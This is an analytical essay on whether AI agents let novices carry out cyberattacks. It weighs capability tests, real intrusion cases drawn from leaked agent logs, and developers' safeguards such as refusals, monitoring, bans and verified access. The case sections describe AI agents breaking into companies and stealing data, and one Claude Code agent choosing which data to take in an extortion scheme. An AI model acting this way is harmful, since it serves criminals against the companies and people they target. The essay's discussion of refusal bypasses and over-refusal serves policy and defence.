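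People predicted the difficulty of the challenges in advance, but except in the top tier, their predictions were a poor guide to how well the models did. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. This is another reason for caution about the term "expert level". GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of the easy challenges, and a skilled user might have rescued some of those attempts where a novice could not.

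Irregular also tested the models on long scenarios that required planning and recovery from mistakes. The average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But its score for evading detection was 52 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51.

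That result matters because AISI's ranges had nobody to evade. Evasion is the ability an attacker would need most on a closely watched network, and the one that barely improved between these two models. But the short tests contained only 22 challenges across all three areas, so the evasion score is based on few tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra agrees that the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, but only if it has the right tools and access. A professional tester would normally have both, but a novice has to obtain them.

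### From the agent's success to the novice's

A model's expert-level performance doesn't show that a novice using it would do as well. The novice still has to get access to the model, install the agent and give it a goal it can pursue. They also have to notice if it stops too early or reports a success that it hasn't achieved. A criminal then has to turn access to the victim's systems into money and avoid arrest, which none of these tests cover.

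Because a novice has to get past every obstacle, making an agent easier to use can increase uplift more than improving the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of novices can set up an agent, 70 percent of those can give it a suitable goal, and the agent then succeeds 90 percent of the time. About 38 percent of novices would succeed. If the agent always succeeded, that would rise to 42 percent. If instead 90 percent of novices could set up the agent, it would rise to 57 percent.

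Unlike the steps of an attack, setting up an agent also has to be done only once. In this example, 40 of every 100 novices never get started, but the other 60 can attack as many targets as they can afford. A friend or a chatbot can help with installation, so this obstacle is more likely to shrink than the need to understand several technical fields ever was.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) proposes a more formal way to use a model's test scores to estimate the harm it might cause. It divides risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm that results. Researchers first estimate each factor for attacks made without AI, then use results on tests such as Cybench and BountyBench as evidence of how much AI has changed it.

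Separating these factors helps because an agent could affect several at once. If it doubled the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one made and the chance of success, there would be eight times as many successful attacks. But a test score measures only the agent. Someone still has to judge how a rise from, say, 40 to 70 percent on a test would change a novice's chance of success against a real company, and there is very little evidence about people to base that judgement on.

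### Novices who have used agents

Glitchwire's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training produced working exploits overnight by prompting Claude Mythos. This suggests that security training is no longer necessary for that task. The result is weaker evidence about complete novices, because engineers at an AI company can program, know how to run an agent and have unusually good access to the model. They had already passed the first two obstacles in the calculation above.

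The undergraduate in Schachner and Wachter's study also used an agent, but she had long experience with computers and worked with older models than those in RAND's re-test.

Student competitions cover many more people, though without random assignment. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that students began solving challenges faster and that more of them took part in categories where novices had rarely succeeded. CyLab Academy considers AI the most plausible main cause. In 2026, some participants used AI agents. The competition's logs contain many wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them.

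A competition rejects each wrong answer at once, so guessing carries little risk unless it leads to disqualification, as some of the agents' behaviour did. Outside a competition, a novice may have to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Sometimes this is as easy as checking whether they have the files they wanted, but it is harder to tell whether the files are genuine or whether the owner has noticed the intrusion. Help Net Security raises the same concern about junior security staff, who can produce more with AI without learning to check its output.

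So far, the people who could benefit from an agent's help don't seem to be the ones using agents most. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 Hack The Box competition had agents. Weaker teams mostly competed without agents and did not catch up. They may have found agents too expensive or too hard to set up, or preferred to learn by doing the work themselves. The result does not show that agents would have failed to help them.

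As of December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial in which complete beginners used one of the newest agents to carry out a practice attack. Such a trial could compare novices using an agent, a chatbot running the same model, or a search engine. The difference between the first two groups would show how much it helps to have the AI do the work itself. Researchers could also test the agent alone on the same tasks, with a one-sentence goal, and test professionals using the agent.

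Expertise would no longer matter for those tasks if the novices with agents did about as well as the agent alone and the professionals did no better. If the professionals did much better, Schneier would be right that skill still counts. The novices would have to install the agent themselves, because being able to do so is the only condition RAND attached to its conclusion.

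## What real attacks show about low-skilled attackers

No published trial has given complete beginners the newest AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from real attacks. People with modest skills have used AI to break into dozens of poorly protected organisations, and one operator reportedly got into more than a hundred. But it is hard to show that any of these attackers was a complete beginner, and harder still to tell what they would have done without AI.

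### Records that attackers left behind

Programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs of what their users ask for. Some attackers left these logs publicly readable online, and Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, collected them. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (August 2026). Unskilled attackers produced malware that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve it. The most skilled built effective systems for breaking into networks, or found a steady supply of zero-days to report or sell.

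| Attacker | Talos's judgement of their skill | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of denial-of-service tools | Little understanding of programming | Basic tools that worked, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| French-speaking thief of login details | Novice to intermediate as a programmer, intermediate at running intrusions | Data from 54 targets |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Novice to intermediate as a programmer, intermediate as an operator | Up to 582 hijacked machines mining at once, and some payments |
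| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker as a programmer | Nearly two million password guesses without a successful login |

Talos could not test these people, so it judged their skill by the questions they asked, the way they dealt with errors and the quality of their final code. The tester, for example, knew the standard security tools but had to ask how to run programs the AI had written.

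These clues are sensible but can mislead. Talos judged another person in the logs, who ran a bulk-email operation, to be intermediate to advanced at running email systems, even though some of this person's instructions to the AI looked like a novice's and were as short as "u do it". Judging skill by results also makes the main finding partly circular. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus, whose operators compromised a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, without directing each step. The toolkit is the main evidence that its operators were capable, and if AI wrote much of it, that evidence is weaker than it would have been a few years ago.

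Most of the people in the table fell between novice and expert. They knew how to run a criminal operation but were weak programmers, and AI could make up for some of that weakness. This fits the earlier point that a specialist is a novice in most of a broad subject. The French-speaking attacker is a real example of collation. This person used AI to gather published research on a known flaw and to extend code that others had released, and Talos found no sign of original research. The attacker succeeded against only about 0.6 percent of the 9,180 possible targets listed, but that still meant 54 victims.

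The mining case provides less evidence about AI. The attacker used AI for other work on the same servers, but Talos found no direct evidence that it had helped to build or spread the mining software.

The sample leaves out attackers who protected or deleted their logs, and probably most of those who only typed questions into a chatbot's website. Talos also chose its cases to show the range of what it had found, so they can't be used to estimate what share of novices have any success. Some people in the logs may not have been criminals. Talos thought one was a legitimate researcher looking for flaws with a company's permission, and it had trouble telling such researchers from attackers who only claimed to have it.

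### Google's warning and Proofpoint's doubts

In September 2026, SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarised a report on the misuse of AI, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. According to the article, AI lets attackers work at a scale normally associated with larger and better-funded groups. This claim applies as much to skilled attackers with few resources, such as three expert programmers with no money, as it does to novices.

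Google's main example does not involve an obvious novice either. An attacker used AI agents that collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own problems along the way. But the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). SiliconANGLE says only that the attacker was probably after money, while SecurityWeek identifies them as TeamPCP, a group that develops its own malicious software and has compromised several services that programmers use to share code. If that is right, the attackers were well above novice level.

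In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group also said that a growing criminal market for AI tools had lowered the barrier for "less sophisticated, poorly-resourced threat actors". A lower barrier makes it easier for novices to start, but it doesn't show how many have started or what they achieved.

Two months after Google's report, Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin that the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better was "marketing nonsense". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports her examples. Proofpoint often finds malware whose code doesn't do what its comments describe. One group that had long sent convincing fraudulent emails began using AI, and its messages got worse. Some didn't match their subject lines, and others were blank. Attackers also used AI to write exploits for a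 set of browser flaws, but the exploits often malfunctioned and were easy for defenders to notice.

Larson was also mostly talking about established attackers. The email group had deceived people successfully before it took up AI, so its decline is evidence that AI can make experienced people careless. We can learn little from it about how AI affects someone who could not have written a convincing email without it.

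The two companies describe overlapping groups of attackers but different outcomes. Google emphasises the speed and scale of attacks, while Larson, who agrees that AI has increased both, emphasises the quality of each attack. Suppose a group used to send 1,000 fraudulent emails a week and fooled 2 percent of the recipients. If AI lets it send 10,000 but halves its success rate, it fools 100 people a week instead of 20. The group would be more dangerous even though its emails had got worse, so Google and Larson could both be right.

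Their broader claims do conflict. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, says in Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* that we can assume all attackers now use AI and have benefited from it. Larson's email group may be a counterexample, unless the time it saved was worth more than the victims it lost.

### Break-ins at more than 100 companies

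In October 2026, Reuters reported that a single operator had sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops, and had breached sites belonging to over 100 companies in a campaign that began on 25 September. Reuters could not determine whether the operator had stolen any data, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). Roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded, at a cost of about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each company breached.

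The operator used Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents towards a goal. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels that probable criminals had left open on the internet. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-language operation with over 1,100 attack projects. Its size, dates and target countries suggest it is the operation Reuters described. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three attackers who used Cairn to gain lasting access and steal money.

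Commentators disagree about how skilled these people were. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria thinks they had almost no technical ability. He points out in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) that they failed to protect their own control panels and that some typed goals as brief as "fetch credit cards". IBTimes UK quotes the opposite view in its headline, *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026).

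An unprotected panel is weak evidence that the attacker is a novice, because Snorre found that professional security testers had made the same mistake and exposed their clients' weaknesses. Brief requests are stronger evidence, but Sanabria does not tie them to the large operation. An automated system in that operation supplied Cairn with working online shops, already sorted by country and traffic. AI may have written the system, but somebody had to decide which shops were worth attacking and keep 14 panels supplied with work.

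The main operator was therefore probably not a complete beginner, though they may have known very little about breaking into websites. Sanabria says that most of the flaws Cairn found were simple and that companies could easily have prevented them. An attacker who can tolerate failing eleven times out of twelve doesn't need to recognise a weak site in advance, because the agents will find out which sites are weak by trying them.

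### Attackers with little skill of their own

OALABS, a group of security researchers, found stronger evidence of a low-skilled attacker when it recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* says the attacker often gave only "vague, low-skill prompts" and let Claude work out the rest. Vague requests to an AI assistant tended to get poor results in the university competition described earlier, but here the agents did the missing research themselves, and the attacker got into at least 14 companies.

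The logs are good evidence because they show the attacker's own words and how much work the agents did, but this attacker was not starting from nothing. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* says the attacker had taken over the server and was running both agents on it. The attacker had therefore already installed an agent, a step RAND thought was the only obstacle left for people without cyber expertise.

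Amazon's security researchers investigated a larger campaign and judged that the attacker had low-to-medium technical ability, greatly increased by AI. The campaign compromised more than 500 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in five weeks, according to a news report that Brownie2019 reposted in *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks*. "Low-to-medium" could cover anyone from a beginner to a fairly competent technician, but the assessment suggests that an attacker no longer needs to be an expert to work at this scale.

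Anthropic's reports contain more dramatic cases but weaker evidence about attackers' skill. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations. The activist broke into at least 14 of them, took data that included details of party donors and members, and set up services where people could look up a political movement's supporters by name. The report mainly documents what the activist achieved with Claude, including the use of a previously undocumented flaw. It gives little sign of what they could do before, though Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat.

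The same report warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. An impressive attack doesn't prove that its author was an expert, or that AI had made a beginner much more capable.

Some of the other people in Anthropic's reports were more experienced than they sound. Two members of a group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing undergraduates, but one of them had worked at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. In 2025, Anthropic reported an extortion operation in which Claude Code made many of the decisions, including which data to take. The person behind it had given Claude a written guide to their preferred methods, which suggests they already had methods of their own.

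Experienced criminals also benefited from AI's broad knowledge. Anthropic investigated people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. It calls several of them advanced, but says such operators often did not understand the particular systems they had entered and relied on AI to make sense of them. One operator went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

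Skill may be becoming a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. An unskilled person who attacks a thousand weak targets may do more harm than an expert who attacks one strong target. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts for Anthropic and questioned the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose.

### More attackers without better attacks

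Sanabria argues that there have long been more easy targets than attackers to exploit them. His main example is the 2016 theft of data from Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a tool, which found over 100,000 working login credentials. The criminals ranked the affected organisations by popularity, and Uber came first. By the time the police arrested them, they had used only one other set of credentials, because two people did not have time to use the rest.

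If attackers are scarce, AI could increase harm without making any attack more sophisticated, either by bringing in new attackers or by letting each existing one try many more targets. An ordinary company that was protected mainly because nobody had got round to attacking it would lose that protection. This would explain how Larson can see no improvement in the quality of attacks while companies still face a growing risk.

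The Uber example is weaker support for the argument than it seems. The criminals attacked the most popular organisation first, so many of the unused credentials may have led to places with little worth stealing. The number of victims also may not grow in proportion to the number of attackers. Ten more people who each spent $5,000 on a different set of online shops, and did as well as the October operator, would breach about 1,000 more companies. But if they all tried the same 1,200 shops, they would mostly get into the same badly protected ones.

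So far, the evidence that AI lets each attacker do more is stronger than the evidence that it has drawn in many new attackers. Hughes and colleagues used a collection of more than 100 million posts to study criminal forums and chat channels, and found that low-skilled people got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made programs. Newcomers also valued the friendships and sense of belonging that came with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot does not replace. People who were already skilled gained the most from using AI to program. But the study appeared in March 2026, before several of the cases described here came to light, and someone who relies on an AI agent may never need to join the forums it studied.

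Choosing a target is another obstacle for novices. Anthropic says people still make most of the decisions about whom to attack, how to make money and whether the results are any good. But the October operator needed only a long list of shops, and novices who don't care whom they attack, like the script kiddies described earlier, can use a list too. This obstacle therefore protects well-defended organisations more than it protects everyone else.

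Making money is harder to automate. The OALABS attacker got into at least 14 companies, but the logs contained no evidence of earnings. Snorre thinks the October operation was collecting access to payment systems to profit from later. Hughes and colleagues describe dull administrative work, such as turning stolen goods into money and handling customers, as a major barrier for criminal businesses. AI may lower this barrier too, since they found it was already changing fraud automation more than technical attacks. A novice can also sell access to someone more experienced.

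An attack that earns nothing can still do harm, because the company has to investigate the break-in, repair its systems and warn its customers. The activist in Anthropic's report, who wasn't mainly after money, exposed people's political views. But criminals who can't earn a living from attacks may stop, so the difficulty of making money probably does more to limit how many people continue than how many try.

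Avoiding arrest takes knowledge that novices often lack. The OALABS attacker also used the same agents to prepare job applications, so the logs contained the attacker's real name, according to HEAL Security. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the logs also revealed a location. An AI agent can increase the risk of arrest by keeping a detailed record of everything its user asked for.

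But an arrest prevents less harm if most of the damage is already done. The criminals in the Uber case had used two sets of credentials when the police caught them. The October operator's agents tried more than 1,200 sites in under four weeks. Even if the police had identified that operator within a month, which would be fast for a crime involving several countries, over 100 companies would already have been victims.

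### Who gets caught and who reports it

Much of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. Talos read logs that their owners had exposed, Snorre found open control panels, and OALABS recovered an attacker's whole working directory. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the security company Gambit discovered a new ransomware gang's campaign through a server the gang had left open to the internet. Careful attackers rarely appear in such evidence. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity in the Cairn panels and suspects that state hackers know how to secure them.

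As a result, these investigations probably overestimate the share of AI-assisted attackers who are unskilled. They may also overestimate how often such attackers fail, if those who make fewer mistakes succeed more often and are harder to find. But an agent could give a novice the skill to break in without the skill to hide.

AI developers' reports have a different bias. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable ones it found. These cases show what is possible, but the success rate among them would greatly overstate how often people succeed. A developer also sees mainly what happens on its own service, so its reports will usually omit people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

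Companies that sell protection have a reason to make threats sound serious. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker's "AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign" in a report that also promotes the company's products. But Unit 42 says in its summary that the confirmed damage came from work the attacker did by hand, while AI searched for targets and started attacks by itself. The findings aren't necessarily false, but people who read a headline about autonomous hacking may not realize how much a skilled person contributed. Larson's employer also sells protection, yet she argues that the threat from AI is exaggerated.

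The hardest problem is that nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without AI. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks one year and 1,050 the next, and 300 of the second year's attacks involved AI. AI might have added only 50, if the other 250 attackers would have used older tools. It might have added all 300, if better defences would otherwise have cut the total to 750. The figures are the same in both cases, so investigators can't use them to work out how many attacks AI added.

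AI developers could gauge how much low-skilled attackers depend on a model by tracking what they do after being banned. If most stop, they probably depended on it. If they carry on with ready-made tools and do about as much damage, AI was adding little. This evidence would be imperfect, because banned attackers can switch to another company's model, and those who stop may have done so for fear of arrest.

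## Why safeguards are harder to draw around a broad subject

Bans and most other safeguards work best when attackers' requests look different from everyone else's, as they often do in a narrow subject. A developer can list the few materials and procedures that worry biosecurity experts and train a model not to give detailed help with them, and hardly anyone outside a few laboratories will notice. Nobody could write such a list for hacking, because programmers, network administrators and security staff use most of the same knowledge every day. Someone who asks whether a particular version of a program has a known flaw might want to patch it or attack it, and would word the question the same way in both cases.

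### What it costs to block a common subject

Suppose people send a chatbot a million requests about computer security in a week, and one in a thousand is malicious. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the malicious requests and mistakenly blocks 2 percent of the legitimate ones would block 900 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. About 96 percent of the requests it blocks would be legitimate. The table compares this filter with some alternatives.

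| Subject and filter | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject, 10,000 requests, 0.2% false alarms | 9 of 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Broad subject, 1 million requests, 0.2% false alarms | 900 of 1,000 | 1,998 | 2 |
| Broad subject, 1 million requests, 2% false alarms | 900 of 1,000 | 19,980 | 22 |
| Broad subject, 1 million requests, stricter filter with 10% false alarms | 990 of 1,000 | 99,900 | 101 |

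Hacking is harder to filter mainly because attackers and defenders ask many of the same things, so a filter will probably make more mistakes. The larger number of requests doesn't by itself make filtering harder. With the same error rates, the filter blocks about two legitimate requests for each malicious one in both subjects, although the total is a hundred times larger in the broad one. The stricter filter in the last row stops 90 more malicious requests than the one in the row above, but it blocks almost 80,000 more legitimate ones, or 888 for each additional malicious one it stops.

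These counts give every mistake equal weight. A developer worried about a pandemic might reasonably block hundreds of harmless questions to prevent one dangerous answer. That is harder to justify for an ordinary hacking question, because the attacker can often find the answer elsewhere, while a blocked defender may leave a flaw unfixed. Blocking an agent hinders an attacker more than blocking a chatbot's answer, because the attacker then has to do the work as well as find the information.

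In biology, too, safeguards block some harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

In cybersecurity, safeguards restrict whole types of useful work. A defender who suspects a flaw may need a proof of concept, a small exploit that shows the flaw is real, to decide whether to fix it first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks under its standard safeguards and 92 percent with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders. For red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to test its defences, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. People without approval lose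 nearly all of the model's help with this work, whether they are criminals or the only technician at a small firm. RAND's human trial had a similar but smaller problem, as models refused half of their users at least once during an authorised exercise.

### Refusals, monitoring and verified access

OpenAI combines several controls, starting with training the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests in the company's own tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

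Those figures come from a deliberately hard test. OpenAI used requests that other AI models had written to get past refusals, and it left out the safeguards that normally run alongside the model. The test therefore doesn't measure how often either model refuses ordinary malicious requests, or how often a dangerous answer reaches a user.

Astra also refused 97 to 98 percent of the biology requests in the same set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern, refusing only 6 to 10 percent of them, so the results don't establish that the narrower hazard is easier to refuse. The biology and cyber requests may have differed in difficulty.

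OpenAI also monitors conversations as they happen. A fast classifier picks out those about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model blocks answers it classifies as too dangerous. Software or a person then reviews some accounts more closely. Depending on the findings, OpenAI may increase its monitoring of the account, apply stricter refusals, limit the account's access or ban it.

Stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts makes false alarms less of a problem. Suppose monitoring identifies a group of accounts whose requests are malicious 5 percent of the time, instead of 0.1 percent. Out of 10,000 requests from these accounts, the strictest filter in the table would block 495 of the 500 malicious requests and 950 legitimate ones. That is about two legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one, compared with 101 when the same filter is applied to everyone. The benefit depends on identifying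 the right accounts, and OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Other developers also ban accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in the analysis mentioned earlier, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two-thirds had used AI to write malware. A request for malware is probably easier to recognise than a question about how a network is set up, so the accounts a developer catches may not be typical of those that misuse its models.

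Another approach, verified access, is to check who users are instead of guessing from what they type. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code, responding to break-ins and testing patches. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for advanced security research. The Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of a set of advanced requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2 percent.

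OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires legal commitments from them, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. Since September 2026, it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. Anthropic and Google also limit their most cyber-capable configurations to separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

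Such schemes suit professionals better than beginners. A security company can show what it does and which systems it has permission to test. A shop owner who wants to check their website may not know the scheme exists, or may not think of themselves as a defender. If most of the access goes to professionals, AI could narrow the skill gap among attackers while widening it among defenders. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's scheme, but OpenAI began by giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It also expected its safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and sometimes to interrupt work that had no obvious connection to security.

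### Whose help the risk thresholds measure

Developers decide how strong their safeguards must be partly by comparing a model's abilities with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. The table gives the two upper levels for biology and cybersecurity, and its definition of High cyber capability comes from the framework's 2025 version.

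| OpenAI threshold | What it describes | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | A novice pursuing a known pathogen | Help to novices |
| Biology, Critical | An expert pursuing a new pathogen | Help to experts |
| Cybersecurity, High | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Automation, for users of any skill |
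| Cybersecurity, Critical | Producing working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal | Autonomous action |

OpenAI's biology thresholds refer to the person who gets the help, while its cyber thresholds refer to what the model can do. This makes some sense, because an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack but a person still has to do most laboratory work. Focusing on the model also lets the company plan for harm with no malicious user. OpenAI requires safeguards against a Critical model taking harmful actions by itself, both during development and after release.

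Neither cyber threshold directly measures uplift for novices. The Critical threshold comes close, because many novices could supply little more than a high-level goal. A model that needs only that would probably help them enormously, if they could get access to it. But a model could help novices a great deal without being Critical. The agents that breached more than 100 companies in October mostly used simple flaws in badly protected websites. Thresholds that emphasise well-protected targets are a sensible way to watch for the most severe attacks, but they can miss many smaller ones.

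OpenAI considers attackers' skill in its more detailed risk assessments. For Astra, it asked whether the model reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort that a severe attack requires, and it considered both small and well-funded operations. Its scenarios included disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses. Few novices would attempt either, though an AI agent could make it easier for them to try.

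OpenAI may release a model even after rating it Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The company released the model two days later, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

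Anthropic gave a similar model a very different label. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a commentary on the launch, Anthropic called Mythos the strongest cyber model it had ever released but placed it in the lower risk category of its own framework. The commentary describes the two models as comparably powerful on the benchmarks they share. The labels may not contradict each other, because OpenAI's describes a capability, whereas a risk category can also reflect safeguards and the likelihood of harm. But a government can't tell from the labels which model is more dangerous or how much either would help a novice.

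### How long control over access can last

Refusals, monitoring, bans and verified access all work best when people have to use a model through its developer. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see who is using every copy, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

The most capable models have so far been closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

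The estimate rests mainly on two models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on AISI's shorter tasks. On the longer simulated attacks, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the shorter tasks. But on a long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the leading cyber models even at release.

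AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than the tests show. But AISI says it can't predict from this result whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If that jump proves hard to copy, the gap could widen again.

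The comparison with Opus 4.6 matters for novices because Opus 4.6 solved all of RAND's practice attacks, so an open-weight model with similar abilities may already be able to as well. This is uncertain because RAND's challenges were attack chains and GLM-5.2 fell further behind on long tasks. Cost is unlikely to deter anyone. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

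If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with abilities similar to Astra's should appear between January and April 2027. Restricting access would then have delayed the spread of those abilities by several months without preventing it. The delay is still useful if defenders use the closed model during that time to find and fix flaws, because attackers who later get an open-weight model will have fewer flaws to exploit.

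Once a comparable open-weight model exists, strict refusals by closed models could hinder defenders more than attackers. A criminal can switch to the open-weight model, but a company may have rules against using it or lack the staff to run it. Many criminals will probably still use closed models if those are better or more convenient. Attackers in several of the cases described earlier used Claude Code and Codex, which gave the developers of those tools a chance to detect and ban them.

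The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and says that cheap, capable open-weight models have helped to reduce attackers' costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It also says that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new. Controls on the most advanced models can do little about such attacks, but ordinary security measures can prevent many of them.

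### What defenders gain from the same knowledge

Collecting scattered information helps defenders for the same reason it helps attackers. The owner of a small online shop who receives a security notice may not know whether it applies to their software, how urgent it is or whether the update will break the payment page. The answers may be spread across the software maker's website, the hosting company's instructions and a few forum posts. A chatbot can collect them and explain them plainly, and an agent with access to the shop's systems may also be able to install the update.

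Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. They can test their own systems openly and as often as they like, and they know or can find out how those systems work. They can stop a particular attack without fixing every weakness. In the step model described earlier, an attacker with a 0.9 chance of success at each of eight steps completes the attack 43 percent of the time. If fixing one weakness reduces the chance at one step to 0.2, the attacker succeeds less than 10 percent of the time, unless there is another way in.

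Professional defenders are already using AI to find many more flaws. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that AI is "democratizing pentesting" (penetration testing). He says government teams are finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control of a machine.

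Software makers are also fixing many flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that some major companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand in one month. When that article appeared in early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both could be true, because some attackers may have started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

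Defenders need to do more than find flaws. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI can help them strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions better, and automate the response. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that an organisation benefits from AI-discovered flaws only if it can rule out false reports, decide what matters most and make the repairs. It recommends having experienced people guide the AI and check its findings. An untrained shop owner may therefore gain more from help with a known flaw than from a long list of possible new ones.

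Nobody knows whether novices gain more from AI as defenders or as attackers. The trials described earlier focused on attack skills, and no similar trial seems to have measured how much AI helps an untrained person protect a real system.

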